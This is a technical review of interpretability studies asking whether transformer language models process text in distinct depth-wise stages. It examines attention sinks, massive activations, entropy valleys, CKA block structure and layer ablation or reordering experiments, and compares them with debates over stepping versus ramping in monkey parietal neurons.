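The researchers fitted a ramping model and a stepping model to the individual trials of 40 neurons whose average responses ramped. The stepping model did better for 31 of them. Both models reproduced the average response fairly well, so the average couldn't distinguish them, but only the stepping model reasonably accounted for how much responses varied from trial to trial. When the researchers aligned the trials by the inferred time of each step, the average ramp became a clean step. They accepted that this aligned average doesn't rule out ramping. A method that looks for one jump in every trial can find one in noise, and aligning the trials by those jumps will also produce a step.

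Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, replied that the comparison was unfair because the stepping model could place its jump anywhere in a trial, while the ramping model had to start at a fixed time. They estimated that the monkey used only about 70 to 300 ms of a display that lasted 500 to 1,000 ms, and a short ramp that starts at an unpredictable moment is easy to mistake for a step. They also cited experiments that presented the evidence as a sequence of shapes, in which the neurons changed their firing by a graded amount with each shape. The effect didn't weaken for later shapes, though one would expect it to if many neurons had already made their only step.

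Better models made ramping and stepping harder to tell apart. Zoltowski (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, gave the ramping model a more realistic relation between the hidden ramp and the firing rate. The revised model accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model, but for many neurons the inferred ramps were so noisy that they were hard to distinguish from steps. Dopamine signals presented the same difficulty. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* classified about half of single trials as ramps and half as steps.

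The best evidence came from recording many neurons at once, which let researchers average over neurons within one decision instead of over many decisions. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 neurons together. If the signal reflects noisy accumulation, it should vary more between trials as time passes, and its values at different moments should be correlated in a particular pattern. Neither prediction depends on the shape of the average, and both held approximately. This is strong evidence that the population accumulates evidence gradually, but weaker evidence that single neurons do, because, as Latimer and colleagues had noted, neurons that step at different times could together produce a ramp within one trial.

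Researchers who study language models have an easier task because they can record every activation without noise, and running the same text again gives practically the same values. They can therefore plot a separate curve for each token and report both the typical width of a single token's transition and the spread of the transitions' midpoints across tokens. In the example above, the width is one layer or less and the spread is about ten layers. Each token changes abruptly, but tokens change at different layers, so no single layer is a boundary for the whole network, and a claim that "layers 1 to 12 handle word form" would be wrong for many tokens.

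The dispute also suggests two precautions. If the step can fall at a different layer for each token, the midpoint of the rival smooth curve must also be allowed to vary by token. A researcher who aligns tokens on their largest jump should locate the jump with one set of measurements and plot a separate set, because using the same set for both could create a false step.

### Phases from the geometry of prediction

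*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, by Gianfranco Lombardo and colleagues, makes the most detailed recent claim based on the shape of depth profiles. They studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a lens, a linear map that adjusts the layer's state so that the model's final output step can predict the next token from it. They then found the directions in the residual stream on which the lens's correction acts most strongly. They call the space spanned by these directions the predictive readout subspace. It is roughly the part of the stream from which the lens reads its prediction.

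Their depth profile shows how similar this subspace is from one layer to the next, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. In all eight models, the similarity rises, stays nearly level and then falls. The team divides the profile into three phases, which take up on average 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth. In their interpretation, the early layers assemble a set of candidate tokens, the middle layers raise one candidate above the others, and the last layers convert that candidate into a form the output step can use.

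Other measurements change along with the profile. The number of directions the states effectively use grows in the first phase and then levels off in nearly all the models. Update lengths grow throughout and grow faster in the last phase, by up to a factor of ten.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, each additional layer of depth goes with 0.89 more layers in the middle phase, 0.11 more in the first and none in the last. In OLMo2 the figures are 0.62, 0.26 and 0.11. Most of the extra layers in deeper models thus seem to be used for choosing between candidates.

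These numbers are weaker evidence for three phases than they appear, because the method for finding breakpoints always returns three. It splits the profile at mid-depth, draws a straight line between the ends of each half, and puts a breakpoint in each half at the layer where the profile lies farthest from that line. Even for a parabola, which has no corners, it would report phases covering 25%, 50% and 25% of the depth, which is not far from the published average.

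The paper defends the three-phase division by showing that smooth, single-peaked curves fit the profiles well. This is evidence that each profile rises to a peak and then falls, but it doesn't show that the slope changes abruptly between phases. The paper also smooths each profile before looking for breakpoints, with a filter that would spread an instantaneous jump over about 5 layers, almost a third of a 16-layer model. The method is therefore unsuited to measuring how sharp a boundary is.

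The detector doesn't fully explain these results, though. The breakpoints barely move when the team changes the number of directions in the subspace. Their spread is at most 3.9% of depth, compared with about 14% if they were scattered at random within each half. The split alone doesn't explain the scaling result either, because if the profiles kept one fixed shape, all the phases would grow in proportion to depth.

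Drift could still produce a first phase of nearly constant length. If we apply the same detector, without smoothing, to the cosine curve for even updates, √(l/(l+1)), the first breakpoint falls at layer 5 in a 32-layer network and at layer 7 in a 64-layer one. The first phase therefore grows by about 0.06 layers for each added layer of depth, somewhat less than the 0.11 found in Qwen2.5. The comparison is only suggestive, because the cosine compares states and the published profile compares readout subspaces. The even-update curve does not fall at the end as the published profile does, so the case for a distinct final phase is stronger than the case for a distinct first one.

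The predictions show no boundary when read with the trained lens. The share of positions where its top guess matches the model's final choice rises steadily across all three phases, reaching about 56% in the middle one. This is an average over tokens, so individual tokens may still switch abruptly. For the same models, the logit lens, which has no trained correction, matches the final choice at about 1% of positions in the first phase, 3% to 10% in the second and 30% to 50% in the third. Lombardo and colleagues explain that the information is present early, in directions that the output step doesn't read. The late surge therefore marks a change of format, not the moment when the model works out its answer. They also state that their interpretation of the phases rests on correlations, without interventions.

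### Boundaries at fixed quarters of depth

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, also report three phases, which they call encoding, elaboration and output preparation. They averaged each prompt's token states and followed that average through the layers of GPT-2 Small (12 layers), TinyLlama (22) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28). They used 150 short prompts, grouped into families designed to isolate different kinds of processing, and ran several controls, which many studies of this kind omit.

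They compared sentence pairs that use an ambiguous word in two senses, such as a river bank and a savings bank. The two representations began to separate at 20% to 25% of the models' depth and kept moving apart up to the last layer, so the models seem to settle on a meaning gradually. But each average covers only fifteen pairs, and it could look just as gradual if individual pairs separated abruptly at different layers. The figure's caption also mentions "mock data", so it is unclear whether the plotted curves are real measurements.

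Pandey and colleagues' evidence for phases is the cosine between successive states. It is low in the first quarter of the layers (0.35 to 0.55 in GPT-2), higher in the middle half (0.70 to 0.85) and somewhat lower in the last quarter (0.60 to 0.70). They describe the boundaries as consistent across the three models, which is true only because they define the phases to change at one quarter and three quarters of the depth. This definition would miss a real change at 15% or 40% of the depth, and averaging within fixed phases does not show how quickly the cosine changes.

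The values do rule out the simplest kind of drift, in which each layer adds an update of the same length, perpendicular to a stream that starts empty. In that case, the cosine would never fall below 0.71 or decline with depth. If the updates in GPT-2 are roughly perpendicular to the stream, a cosine of 0.35 to 0.55 means that the early ones are 1.5 to 2.7 times as long as the stream vector. Relative to the stream, early layers thus make unusually large changes, as Jastrzębski and colleagues found in some image classifiers, and the last layers make larger changes than the middle ones. These differences in size alone don't show that the layers do different kinds of work.

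To show that the phases come from training, Pandey and colleagues repeated the measurement in networks with random weights. The cosine stayed above 0.92 at every layer and the phases disappeared. This shows that training changes the profile, but it isn't evidence against drift in the trained model. If the stream in the first example begins with an embedding three units long instead of empty, the same even updates produce a cosine that starts at √(9/10), or 0.95, and rises from there. The layers behave as before, but the apparent early phase disappears because the updates are now small compared with the embedding. A random network may lack phases for the same reason.

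Their layer-shuffling control doesn't help either, because shuffling destroys any smooth trend, including one produced by drift. A more informative control would keep the trained model's embedding and the measured length of each update, and randomise only the directions. Gahtan and colleagues used matched baselines of this type, which let them attribute their models' low scores to correlations between updates rather than to unequal lengths. If random directions reproduced the high and low cosines that Pandey and colleagues found, update length alone would account for the three phases.

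## Can a boundary be sharp and still mark no change in what is computed?

One of the sharpest proposed boundaries in language models is near the input. Within one or two early layers, the first token's vector becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the other tokens' vectors, and two other measurements usually jump at the same depth. This sharpness doesn't establish that the later layers compute something different, but researchers can test that directly because they know what produces the jump.

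### Measurements that jump together

The first measurement is the length of the first token's vector. A handful of massive activations account for most of that length. In many models, the first token is the same marker for every text.

In each attention head, a token's attention weights sum to one, so the head must put weight somewhere even when it has nothing useful to attend to. Many heads put it on the first token, which carries little information. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

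The third is a fall in entropy, known as a compression valley. Suppose we stack a text's token vectors as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into perpendicular directions, and the square of the j-th singular value, σ(j)², is the total squared length along the j-th direction. If p(j) is that direction's share of the total, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(j) log₂ p(j)

The entropy of the vectors is zero if they all lie along one line and log₂ n if they spread evenly over n directions. A low value is supposed to mean that the model has compressed its representation.

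Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured the length of the first token's vector, the entropy of the representations and the share of heads that were sinks. They used 7,500 maths problems for six models, the smallest with 410 million parameters, and a single problem for larger models of up to 120 billion. When the first token's vector grew, the entropy fell below 0.5 bits and in some models nearly every head became a sink. From one layer to the next, changes in the vector's length correlated at −0.9 with changes in entropy and at 0.58 with changes in the share of sink heads. The strength of the sinks varied with the text, but the layer where the jump occurred did not, and in Pythia 410M it was always layer 5. Tests on code, web text and other maths problems gave very similar curves.

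### Why one long vector lowers the entropy

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a single very long vector forces the entropy down. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others line up with the first. Then

σ(1)² ≥ M + αR

The largest squared singular value is the greatest total squared length along any single direction, so it is at least the total along the first token's direction. That total is M + αR, where M comes from the first token and αR from the others.

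For example, if the first token's vector has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 10, then M = 1,000,000 and R = 99 × 100 = 9,900. Even if α is zero, one direction accounts for at least 1,000,000/1,009,900, or 99%, of the variance (here the total squared length). By the paper's bound, the entropy is then at most 0.14 bits.

Now suppose that all 100 vectors are perpendicular and that the first one also had length 10 one layer earlier. The entropy at that earlier layer was log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. It falls to 0.14 bits even though the other 99 vectors don't change. Without the first token, the entropy is 6.63 bits at both layers.

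The entropy also barely depends on the other tokens. It stays between 0 and 0.14 bits whether those 99 vectors spread over 99 directions or collapse onto a single line. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy nearly matches the theoretical bound. The length of the first token's vector therefore explains the valley almost completely, and the valley provides very little evidence about whether the model compresses the rest of the text. A simple control is to recompute the entropy without the first token.

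### How the boundary arises

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause with an ablation. In the first layer of Llama 3 8B, they removed only what the MLP adds to the first token. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of sink heads fell from 85–100% to zero. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations over several layers, and the drop in entropy disappeared completely only when the ablation covered all those layers. In some models, sinks survived even though the entropy recovered.

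In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations, which they call spikes, from where they appear to where they are removed. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the MLP of layer 7 adds the extreme values, and the MLPs of layers 35 and 36 cancel them by adding their negatives. In the models they studied, the layers in between typically contribute a hundred to a thousand times less to the affected coordinates. Because the residual stream is a running total, the middle layers don't have to do anything to produce the long flat stretch in the middle of the depth profile.

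Their analysis also explains why the onset doesn't depend on the input. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so nothing else in the text can affect its vector. If every text begins with the same marker, then at each layer that vector is the same in every text. Even without a fixed marker, between 98.4% and 99.9% of vocabulary tokens produced a spike when placed first, across the seven models tested. Because the architecture nearly guarantees the same onset across thousands of texts, that consistency is weaker evidence of stability here than it would be for most proposed boundaries.

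Spikes lead to sinks through the rescaling that each layer applies to its input. When a vector has a few enormous values, rescaling brings those values to a moderate size and shrinks the rest to nearly zero. The result is nearly the same vector whatever the token was, and many heads learn to attend to it by default. Attending to a sink at the first token largely turns a head off because, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note, the vector the head copies from there is close to zero and adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

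### Mix-Compress-Refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues built on these findings to propose a theory of how language models organise their computation, called Mix-Compress-Refine. In the first phase, which takes up at most about 20% of the depth, heads spread their attention widely and mix information between tokens. The second phase begins when massive activations appear. Sinks then halt most of the mixing, and the model compresses its representation into a few dominant directions. In the third phase, which starts at about 85% of the depth, the tokens' vectors return to similar lengths, and heads attend to a few specific positions to refine the prediction.

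The claim about mixing has the better support. The mixing score, which is the average entropy of each token's attention weights, fell from 0.7 or more to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers. Every token contributes to that average, so the fall is a real change in how heads treat the text. In some models, though, the first phase is only one layer long.

Compression is harder to defend, since the entropy mostly measures the length of one vector. The same valley in entropy can have different causes. In Gemma 7B, for example, the first token's vector is long from the start, and the entropy falls because the other tokens' vectors get shorter.

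The paper also cites as evidence classifiers trained on each layer's activations. Those trained on layers at 25% to 75% of the depth did 10% to 20% better than those trained on early and late layers, which the paper attributes to compression. But the entropy describes the tokens within one text, while a classifier has to distinguish between texts. A first-token vector that is the same in every text can't help with that.

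The timing doesn't fit well either. When the team used the logit lens to read answers to multiple-choice questions from intermediate layers, accuracy in the larger models stayed flat until 40% to 60% of the depth and then rose sharply. They suggested that the lag occurs because the middle MLPs need time to process the compressed signal. They did not count the rise as the start of another phase, because no massive activation appears or disappears there. The rise may partly reflect a change of format, which can look like new information through the logit lens. Still, the largest change in accuracy falls in the middle of a proposed phase.

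### Models trained without the boundary

If the jump marks the start of work the model needs, a model trained without it should perform worse. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, most of them on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The sink ratio is roughly the share of attention heads that act as sinks.

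| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Outputs of attention and MLP also rescaled | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with attention inputs rescaled only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function in place of rescaling | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss counted only from position 1,024 on | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

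In the second, third and fourth versions, the spikes shrink by a factor of 7 to 40 while the sinks remain. In the last version, most sinks disappear while the spikes grow tenfold. The gates suppress both. Perplexity hardly changes in any of them, so a model can predict text well without spikes or sinks, and neither depends on the other. Sun and colleagues conclude that they occur together largely because standard transformers rescale the input to each part of a layer but not its output.

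The gating results also suggest that sinks let a model silence heads according to the context. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token's current representation, so the model can switch the head off without sending its attention to a sink. When each head's gate had a fixed setting instead, the sink ratio stayed at 41.3%. Models seem to need some form of this context-dependent control, and they can use it at any layer, with or without a jump in the depth profile.

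Sun and colleagues measured spikes and sinks but not the entropy valley. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (Su, 2026) looked for the valley in models of about 450 million parameters by counting the directions needed to capture 99% of the variance. The standard model showed the expected valley, but the gated model had no clear one, and its average attention to the first token was 0.009, compared with 0.258 in the standard model. The gated model also performed slightly better, with a perplexity of 14.64 against 14.79 and an average accuracy of 48.8% against 48.1% on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Su suggests that gates filter out irrelevant context gradually, at every layer. If so, the gated model would do this filtering without needing a separate compression phase or the boundary that marks it.

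### The case that massive activations have a function

Vemula (2026) argues in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* that massive activations serve a function. Some researchers suspect that they arise because one residual stream has to serve as both working space and final answer. To test this, Vemula split the stream in two. Layers can write to and erase from the first stream, while the second only accumulates results and feeds the output step. If the conflict between the two uses caused massive activations, the second stream should have had none.

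It still had outliers, in models of 160 and 290 million parameters. In the larger one, the outlier was smaller than in a standard model, with the typical size of the largest coordinate at 7.0 times the median rather than 28.3 times. But it was more concentrated on the first token, where it was 3.4 times its average size over all tokens. A stronger penalty on writing to the second stream raised this ratio to 4.7. Vemula infers that models rebuild the outlier wherever they read out their answer, because they rely on it.

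This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The second stream receives its content from the first through a learned map that starts as a plain copy, and its outlier sits in the same coordinate as the first stream's, so the model may have copied the outlier. In the standard model, the corresponding figure for the first token was 1.01, so the outlier there showed no preference for that token. A further version, which rescales queries and keys, reached about the same perplexity with a figure of only 0.13. Each version had only one training run. The experiment does show that separating the answer from working space doesn't prevent outliers, but outliers could recur under many designs without being necessary in any of them.

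Training may explain why massive activations keep appearing. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, note that rescaling makes a vector's length almost irrelevant to what the next layer computes, but not to the gradients that update the weights. Gradients that pass back through the rescaling step shrink in proportion to the vector's length. A token that many others attend to receives gradients from all of them, and a long vector reduces the total. In their ablations, the gradient multiplied by the vector's length stayed nearly constant, as expected if gradients shrink in this way. A massive activation could therefore help keep training stable without marking any change in how the trained model processes text.

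### Removing the outlier from a finished model

Findings from a model trained without spikes may not apply to a standard model, which may have come to depend on them. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) tested for this dependence in three already trained models by clamping the three most extreme coordinates to ordinary values at every layer.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention to first token before | Attention to first token after |
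|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia-410m | 3.4 | 9.2 | 0.640 | 0.713 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.2 | 14.1 | 0.675 | 0.049 |

The damage is very large, given that Llama-3-8B would have a loss of only 11.8 if it gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Clamping three random coordinates instead raised the loss by at most 0.18. The attention sinks vanished only in Llama-3-8B, so losing them can't have caused the damage in the other two models.

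Rescaling probably accounts for part of the damage. In the earlier example, suppose nearly all of the first token's length of 1,000 lies in three coordinates and the rest of its vector has length 10. Rescaling normally divides the rest by about 1,000, but after clamping it divides by only about 10, so the next layer receives the other coordinates about a hundred times larger than in training. Random coordinates are a poor control for this, because clamping them barely changes the vector's length. Li also clamped the coordinates on every token, so some of the harm may come from tokens that have no spike. The test covered only eight sequences.

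The finished models clearly depend on these values, but that isn't enough to show that a stage begins there. The spike is nearly the same for every text, so it works much like a constant that the later layers depend on. Removing a constant can ruin a computation even if the constant isn't a step in it. A more informative test would replace each extreme value with its average over many texts. If the loss barely changed, the later layers would need the value to be present, but not any information it might carry about the text.

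Removing too little can also mislead. McClendon and colleagues found that, early in Pythia-410m's training, ablating any one of the three main coordinates lowered attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015, while ablating all three lowered it by 0.08. An experimenter who ablated them only one at a time would have concluded that none mattered much.

### Blocks that a few images create

The same problem appeared earlier in image networks. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) used CKA to compare every pair of layers in image classifiers. In large networks, the resulting map contained a big square block with clear edges. The block looked like a stage because it covered a long run of layers that all seemed to arrange the images in nearly the same way.

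They traced the block to one principal component, a single direction of variation that dominated every layer in it. When they removed that component, the block almost disappeared. CKA's formula shows why. It weights each pair of components by the product of their variances, so a dominant component counts far more than its share. Suppose that two layers share a component that holds 90% of the variance in each, and that the remaining 10% has nothing in common. CKA is then at least

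0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.988

A map would show these layers as almost identical, whatever they do with the rest of the information.

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traces the component to a small group of images that produced far larger activations than the rest. In one network these images all had blue backgrounds, while in another that differed only in its random seed, the backgrounds were white. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly, but plain white ones did not.

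The researchers then left the most dominant 10% of images out of the comparison, and the block disappeared in all three networks they checked. In one of them, leaving out 1% was enough. They hadn't changed the networks, so the block reflected how the layers treat a few images and revealed little about the other 90%.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever one component held more than 20% of a layer's variance. These networks had no block, and their accuracy was no worse (on one dataset it was slightly better). They caution that the penalty may have had other effects, which makes it hard to say how the block itself relates to accuracy.

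Their procedure can test any proposed boundary by identifying the tokens, inputs or coordinates it depends on, removing them, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. The simplest version removes them only from the measurement. If the boundary then disappears, it reflected only those few items. If it survives, the next step is to remove what it depends on from the model, ideally by training without it as well as by ablation, since ablation alone can't distinguish a stage from a constant that later layers happen to need. The blocks that Lad and colleagues report in CKA maps of language models especially need the first check, because a single massive activation can dominate such a map, as the blue backgrounds did.

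## Does later computation depend on the proposed stage?

Ablating a massive activation can ruin a model's performance even though the activation carries almost no information about the text, so damage alone doesn't show that the ablation removed a stage. When researchers call a run of layers "causally necessary," they can mean four different things, each tested by a different experiment, and a model can pass one test and fail another.

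| Claim | Experiment | Drift predicts | Stages predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single layer is needed | Delete one layer | Mild damage at every depth | Mild or severe damage, depending on how a stage divides its work |
| A whole block is needed | Delete a run of adjacent layers | Damage depends on how many layers go, not which | Removing a whole stage does more damage than removing as many layers from several stages |
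| The order of blocks matters | Swap, reverse or shuffle layers | Little damage anywhere | Little damage within a stage, more across a boundary |
| Later layers use what the block wrote | Delete the block and record later updates | Later updates change only to make up for the loss | Later layers compute something different, and worse |

The last claim is closest to the definition of a stage, but most of the published evidence concerns the other three.

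### Deleting one layer

Lad and colleagues propose four stages. In detokenization, early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. In feature engineering, the next layers build features of the text's meaning. In prediction ensembling, many components each contribute a little to turning those features into candidate next tokens. In residual sharpening, the last layers suppress whatever would add noise to the prediction.

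The study covered 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but its main interventions were run on only eight, four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Each intervention either deleted one layer or swapped two adjacent ones, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions, but the damage depended heavily on which layers were changed. Changing the first layer left every model's predictions close to random guessing over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little damage.

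This pattern doesn't fit uniform drift, because the first layer isn't interchangeable with the others. Lad and colleagues suggest this layer works as an extension of the embedding. But that would put a boundary after layer 1, while detokenization is supposed to cover several layers. The deletions also show no boundary in the middle of the network, where feature engineering should give way to prediction ensembling. The evidence for that division comes mainly from probes and neuron counts.

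Lad and colleagues' CKA maps show blocks of similar layers in several models. They computed the maps from the last token of each text, which reduces the risk that a massive activation on the first token created the blocks but doesn't remove the similarity that comes from summing updates. They also say that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages may share a layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

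How well a model tolerates the deletion of middle layers also depends on the task. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that deleting a single layer can sharply lower scores on GSM8K (school maths problems) and HumanEval+ (programming problems). The position of the layers whose deletion caused these drops varied by model family and task. Ordinary text contains many tokens that are easy to predict, so a model can keep most of its top predictions and still lose the ability to carry out a long calculation.

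### Changing the order

A swap tests something more specific than a deletion. Let F and G be the functions that two adjacent layers compute, with F normally first. The difference between the normal result and the swapped one is

[G(h + F(h)) − G(h)] − [F(h + G(h)) − F(h)]

The first bracket is G's response to what F added, and the second is F's response to what G would add if it ran first. The swap does no damage if neither layer responds to the other, or if the two responses are equal, as in network C, whose identical layers each close half of the remaining gap. A harmless swap therefore doesn't show that the layers are independent.

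Lad and colleagues found that swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them. They also compared the layers' outputs before and after a swap in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. In the first half of each network, when an MLP moved one place earlier, its output was more like that of the layer it replaced than like its own usual output. This flexibility fell sharply around the midpoint, and later MLPs produced much the same output in either position. This is better evidence for a mid-network boundary than the damage from swaps, because it shows a change in how the layers respond to their input. The attention heads were less consistent across the two models. In the later layers, they became more sensitive to position in Pythia but more redundant in GPT-2.

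Two layers that can be swapped may still contribute different things. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compared swapping two layers with copying one layer's weights into the other's place. In every model tested, copying changed the predictions at least as much as swapping. Copying can change more because it loses one layer's contribution, while swapping keeps both. In network A of the four-layer example, swapping layers 2 and 3 changes nothing, but copying layer 2 into layer 3's place leaves a too large and b too small.

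Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, applied such changes to long runs of layers, mostly in the 32-layer Llama2-7B. They left the first and last few layers alone and changed everything between them in one of several ways:

- **Copying:** Replacing all the middle layers with copies of the central one did the most damage, more than leaving them out.
- **Skipping:** Performance fell gradually as more middle layers went.
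- **Parallel running:** Every middle layer received the same input, and the next layer received the average of their outputs. This did less damage than skipping, except on maths problems.
- **Reversing:** Running the middle layers backwards did less damage than running them in parallel.
- **Shuffling:** A random order, averaged over ten trials, did less damage than the reverse order.

The middle layers don't all make the same update, since copying failed, but many of their contributions still work in a different order, since shuffling succeeded. For most tasks, the middle of Llama2-7B therefore resembles network A, whose layers write different things without depending on one another's results. Maths and other reasoning tasks depended more on layer order. In one example, a model with parallel layers set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated three times $16.50 as $50.50. Reordering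 harmed Pythia-6.9B more than Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B.

The parallel test is harder to interpret than it looks. If M layers receive the same state h and the researcher averages their outputs, the result is

h + (1/M) × (sum of the M updates)

Averaging the updates from M parallel layers makes the total update M times smaller than adding them would. Some of the damage may therefore come from weak updates instead of lost communication between layers. Sun, Pickett and colleagues found that feeding the average back through the same parallel layers several times improved performance, and that the best number of repeats grew roughly in proportion to M. They suggest that some layers contribute only once others have supplied a suitable input. But we would also expect a proportional increase if the repeats mainly made up for the smaller update. Adding the parallel updates instead of averaging them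 would help separate the two explanations.

None of these tests compares reordering within a proposed stage with reordering across its boundary. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) comes close with models that gained whole blocks of layers during training, so the block boundaries were known. Reversing four consecutive layers did the most damage when the four included the last two layers of one block and the first two of the next. This shows that the method can detect a real boundary, but not that the blocks are stages. The effects of intervening on each layer repeated from block to block, which suggests that the blocks perform similar computations.

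A language model can perform well without a fixed layer order. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained an architecture that sets the order of its layers for each input, and it performed competitively with standard designs. The order differed between languages and scripts. Ordinary models are trained with a single fixed order, so their layers can come to depend on it.

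### What later layers use

Csordás and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether later layers use earlier results. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and usually used ten GSM8K problems.

They first measured the length of each layer's update relative to the residual stream it is added to. This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Accumulation alone would not produce this drop, because if the updates were equal in length and perpendicular to each other, the ratio after l layers would be about 1/√l, which declines smoothly from 0.18 at layer 30 to 0.14 at layer 50.

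They then measured the cosine between each layer's update and the stream. A positive value suggests that the layer strengthens existing content, and a negative value that it erases some of it. The cosine was mostly positive near the start, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Near the middle it switched sharply to positive, and later layers mostly strengthened existing content. The sign is only a rough guide to what a layer does, because a layer that erases one feature while writing another would look the same as one that only erases.

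The next step was an intervention. They skipped layer s, let the change pass through the rest of the network, and compared each later layer's update u(l) with the update ū(l) that it made after the skip:

effect of s on l = ‖u(l) − ū(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

In the four-layer example, deleting layer 1 has an effect of 0 on layer 3 in network A and 0.5 in network B. For Llama, the researchers took the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, so as not to miss rare dependences. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed later updates a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the model's output about as much. The late layers therefore seem to make important contributions that don't rely much on one another.

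Taking the maximum over tokens makes the small effects in the second half more convincing, since even the most affected token changed little. It also makes the large effects in the first half less convincing, because a few unusual tokens could produce them. Even a large effect doesn't prove a division of labour, since deleting the first layer of network C has an effect of 1 on every later layer.

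A further experiment tested how much each layer affects later tokens. The researchers skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and recorded changes only after that position, so any effect had to travel through attention. Skipping layers in the first half of the model affected later tokens, while skipping those in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. The model therefore reuses results from the first half when it processes later tokens, and the second half mostly adjusts the prediction for the current token. Predictions read from intermediate layers with the logit lens also began to approach the final prediction at about the same depth.

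By this evidence, the first half of Llama 3.1 70B meets both requirements for a stage. It gathers information across tokens, which the second half mostly doesn't do, and later layers depend on the result. But this divides the model into two parts rather than four, and the division doesn't hold in every model. In Qwen3 32B, early layers seemed to add information without building on one another's results from earlier tokens. Integration across tokens began only around layer 40, where a single layer moved most of the information.

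The researchers also removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer separately, so that the change couldn't spread. They found a few strong links between particular layers, some far apart. These links resemble induction circuits.

### A sharp change but no new kinds of computation

Csordás and colleagues report a sharp change halfway through the network, and they also conclude that deeper models don't learn new kinds of computation. These findings are compatible because the first compares the two halves of one model, while the second compares a deep model with a shallow one.

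For that comparison, they trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's states. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. For example, a layer a quarter of the way through the 14B model was easiest to predict from one about a quarter of the way through the 1.5B model. The larger model therefore appears to spread the same process over more layers. If it had used its extra layers for a new stage, some of its layers should have had no good match in the smaller model. This result is still compatible with a boundary between two stages, as long as the parts before and after it grow in proportion.

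The maps compare states rather than the operations that produce them, and different computations can produce similar states. The team also tested only one pair of models, because training that many maps takes a lot of compute.

They also looked for new computation by testing whether harder problems use later layers. Their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect on future tokens. It didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. This is consistent with the finding that maths is sensitive to layer order, because a model may need a fixed series of steps for every calculation, easy or hard, and shuffling the layers would disrupt those steps.

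### How deletion can mislead

Later layers may compensate for a deletion, an effect researchers call self-repair. If a layer normally raises the correct token's logit by 2, and later layers add an extra 1.5 when it is missing, deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.5. The layer then looks only a quarter as important as it is. Lad and colleagues offer self-repair as one possible reason why middle layers seem so dispensable.

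The best reply is to measure the later updates as well as the output, because any self-repair has to appear in those updates. For the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the later updates changed little and the output still got worse, so self-repair can't be masking much. It could be masking more in the first half, where later updates changed a lot. Even that wouldn't by itself support a stage account, since the layers of network C also compensate for one another.

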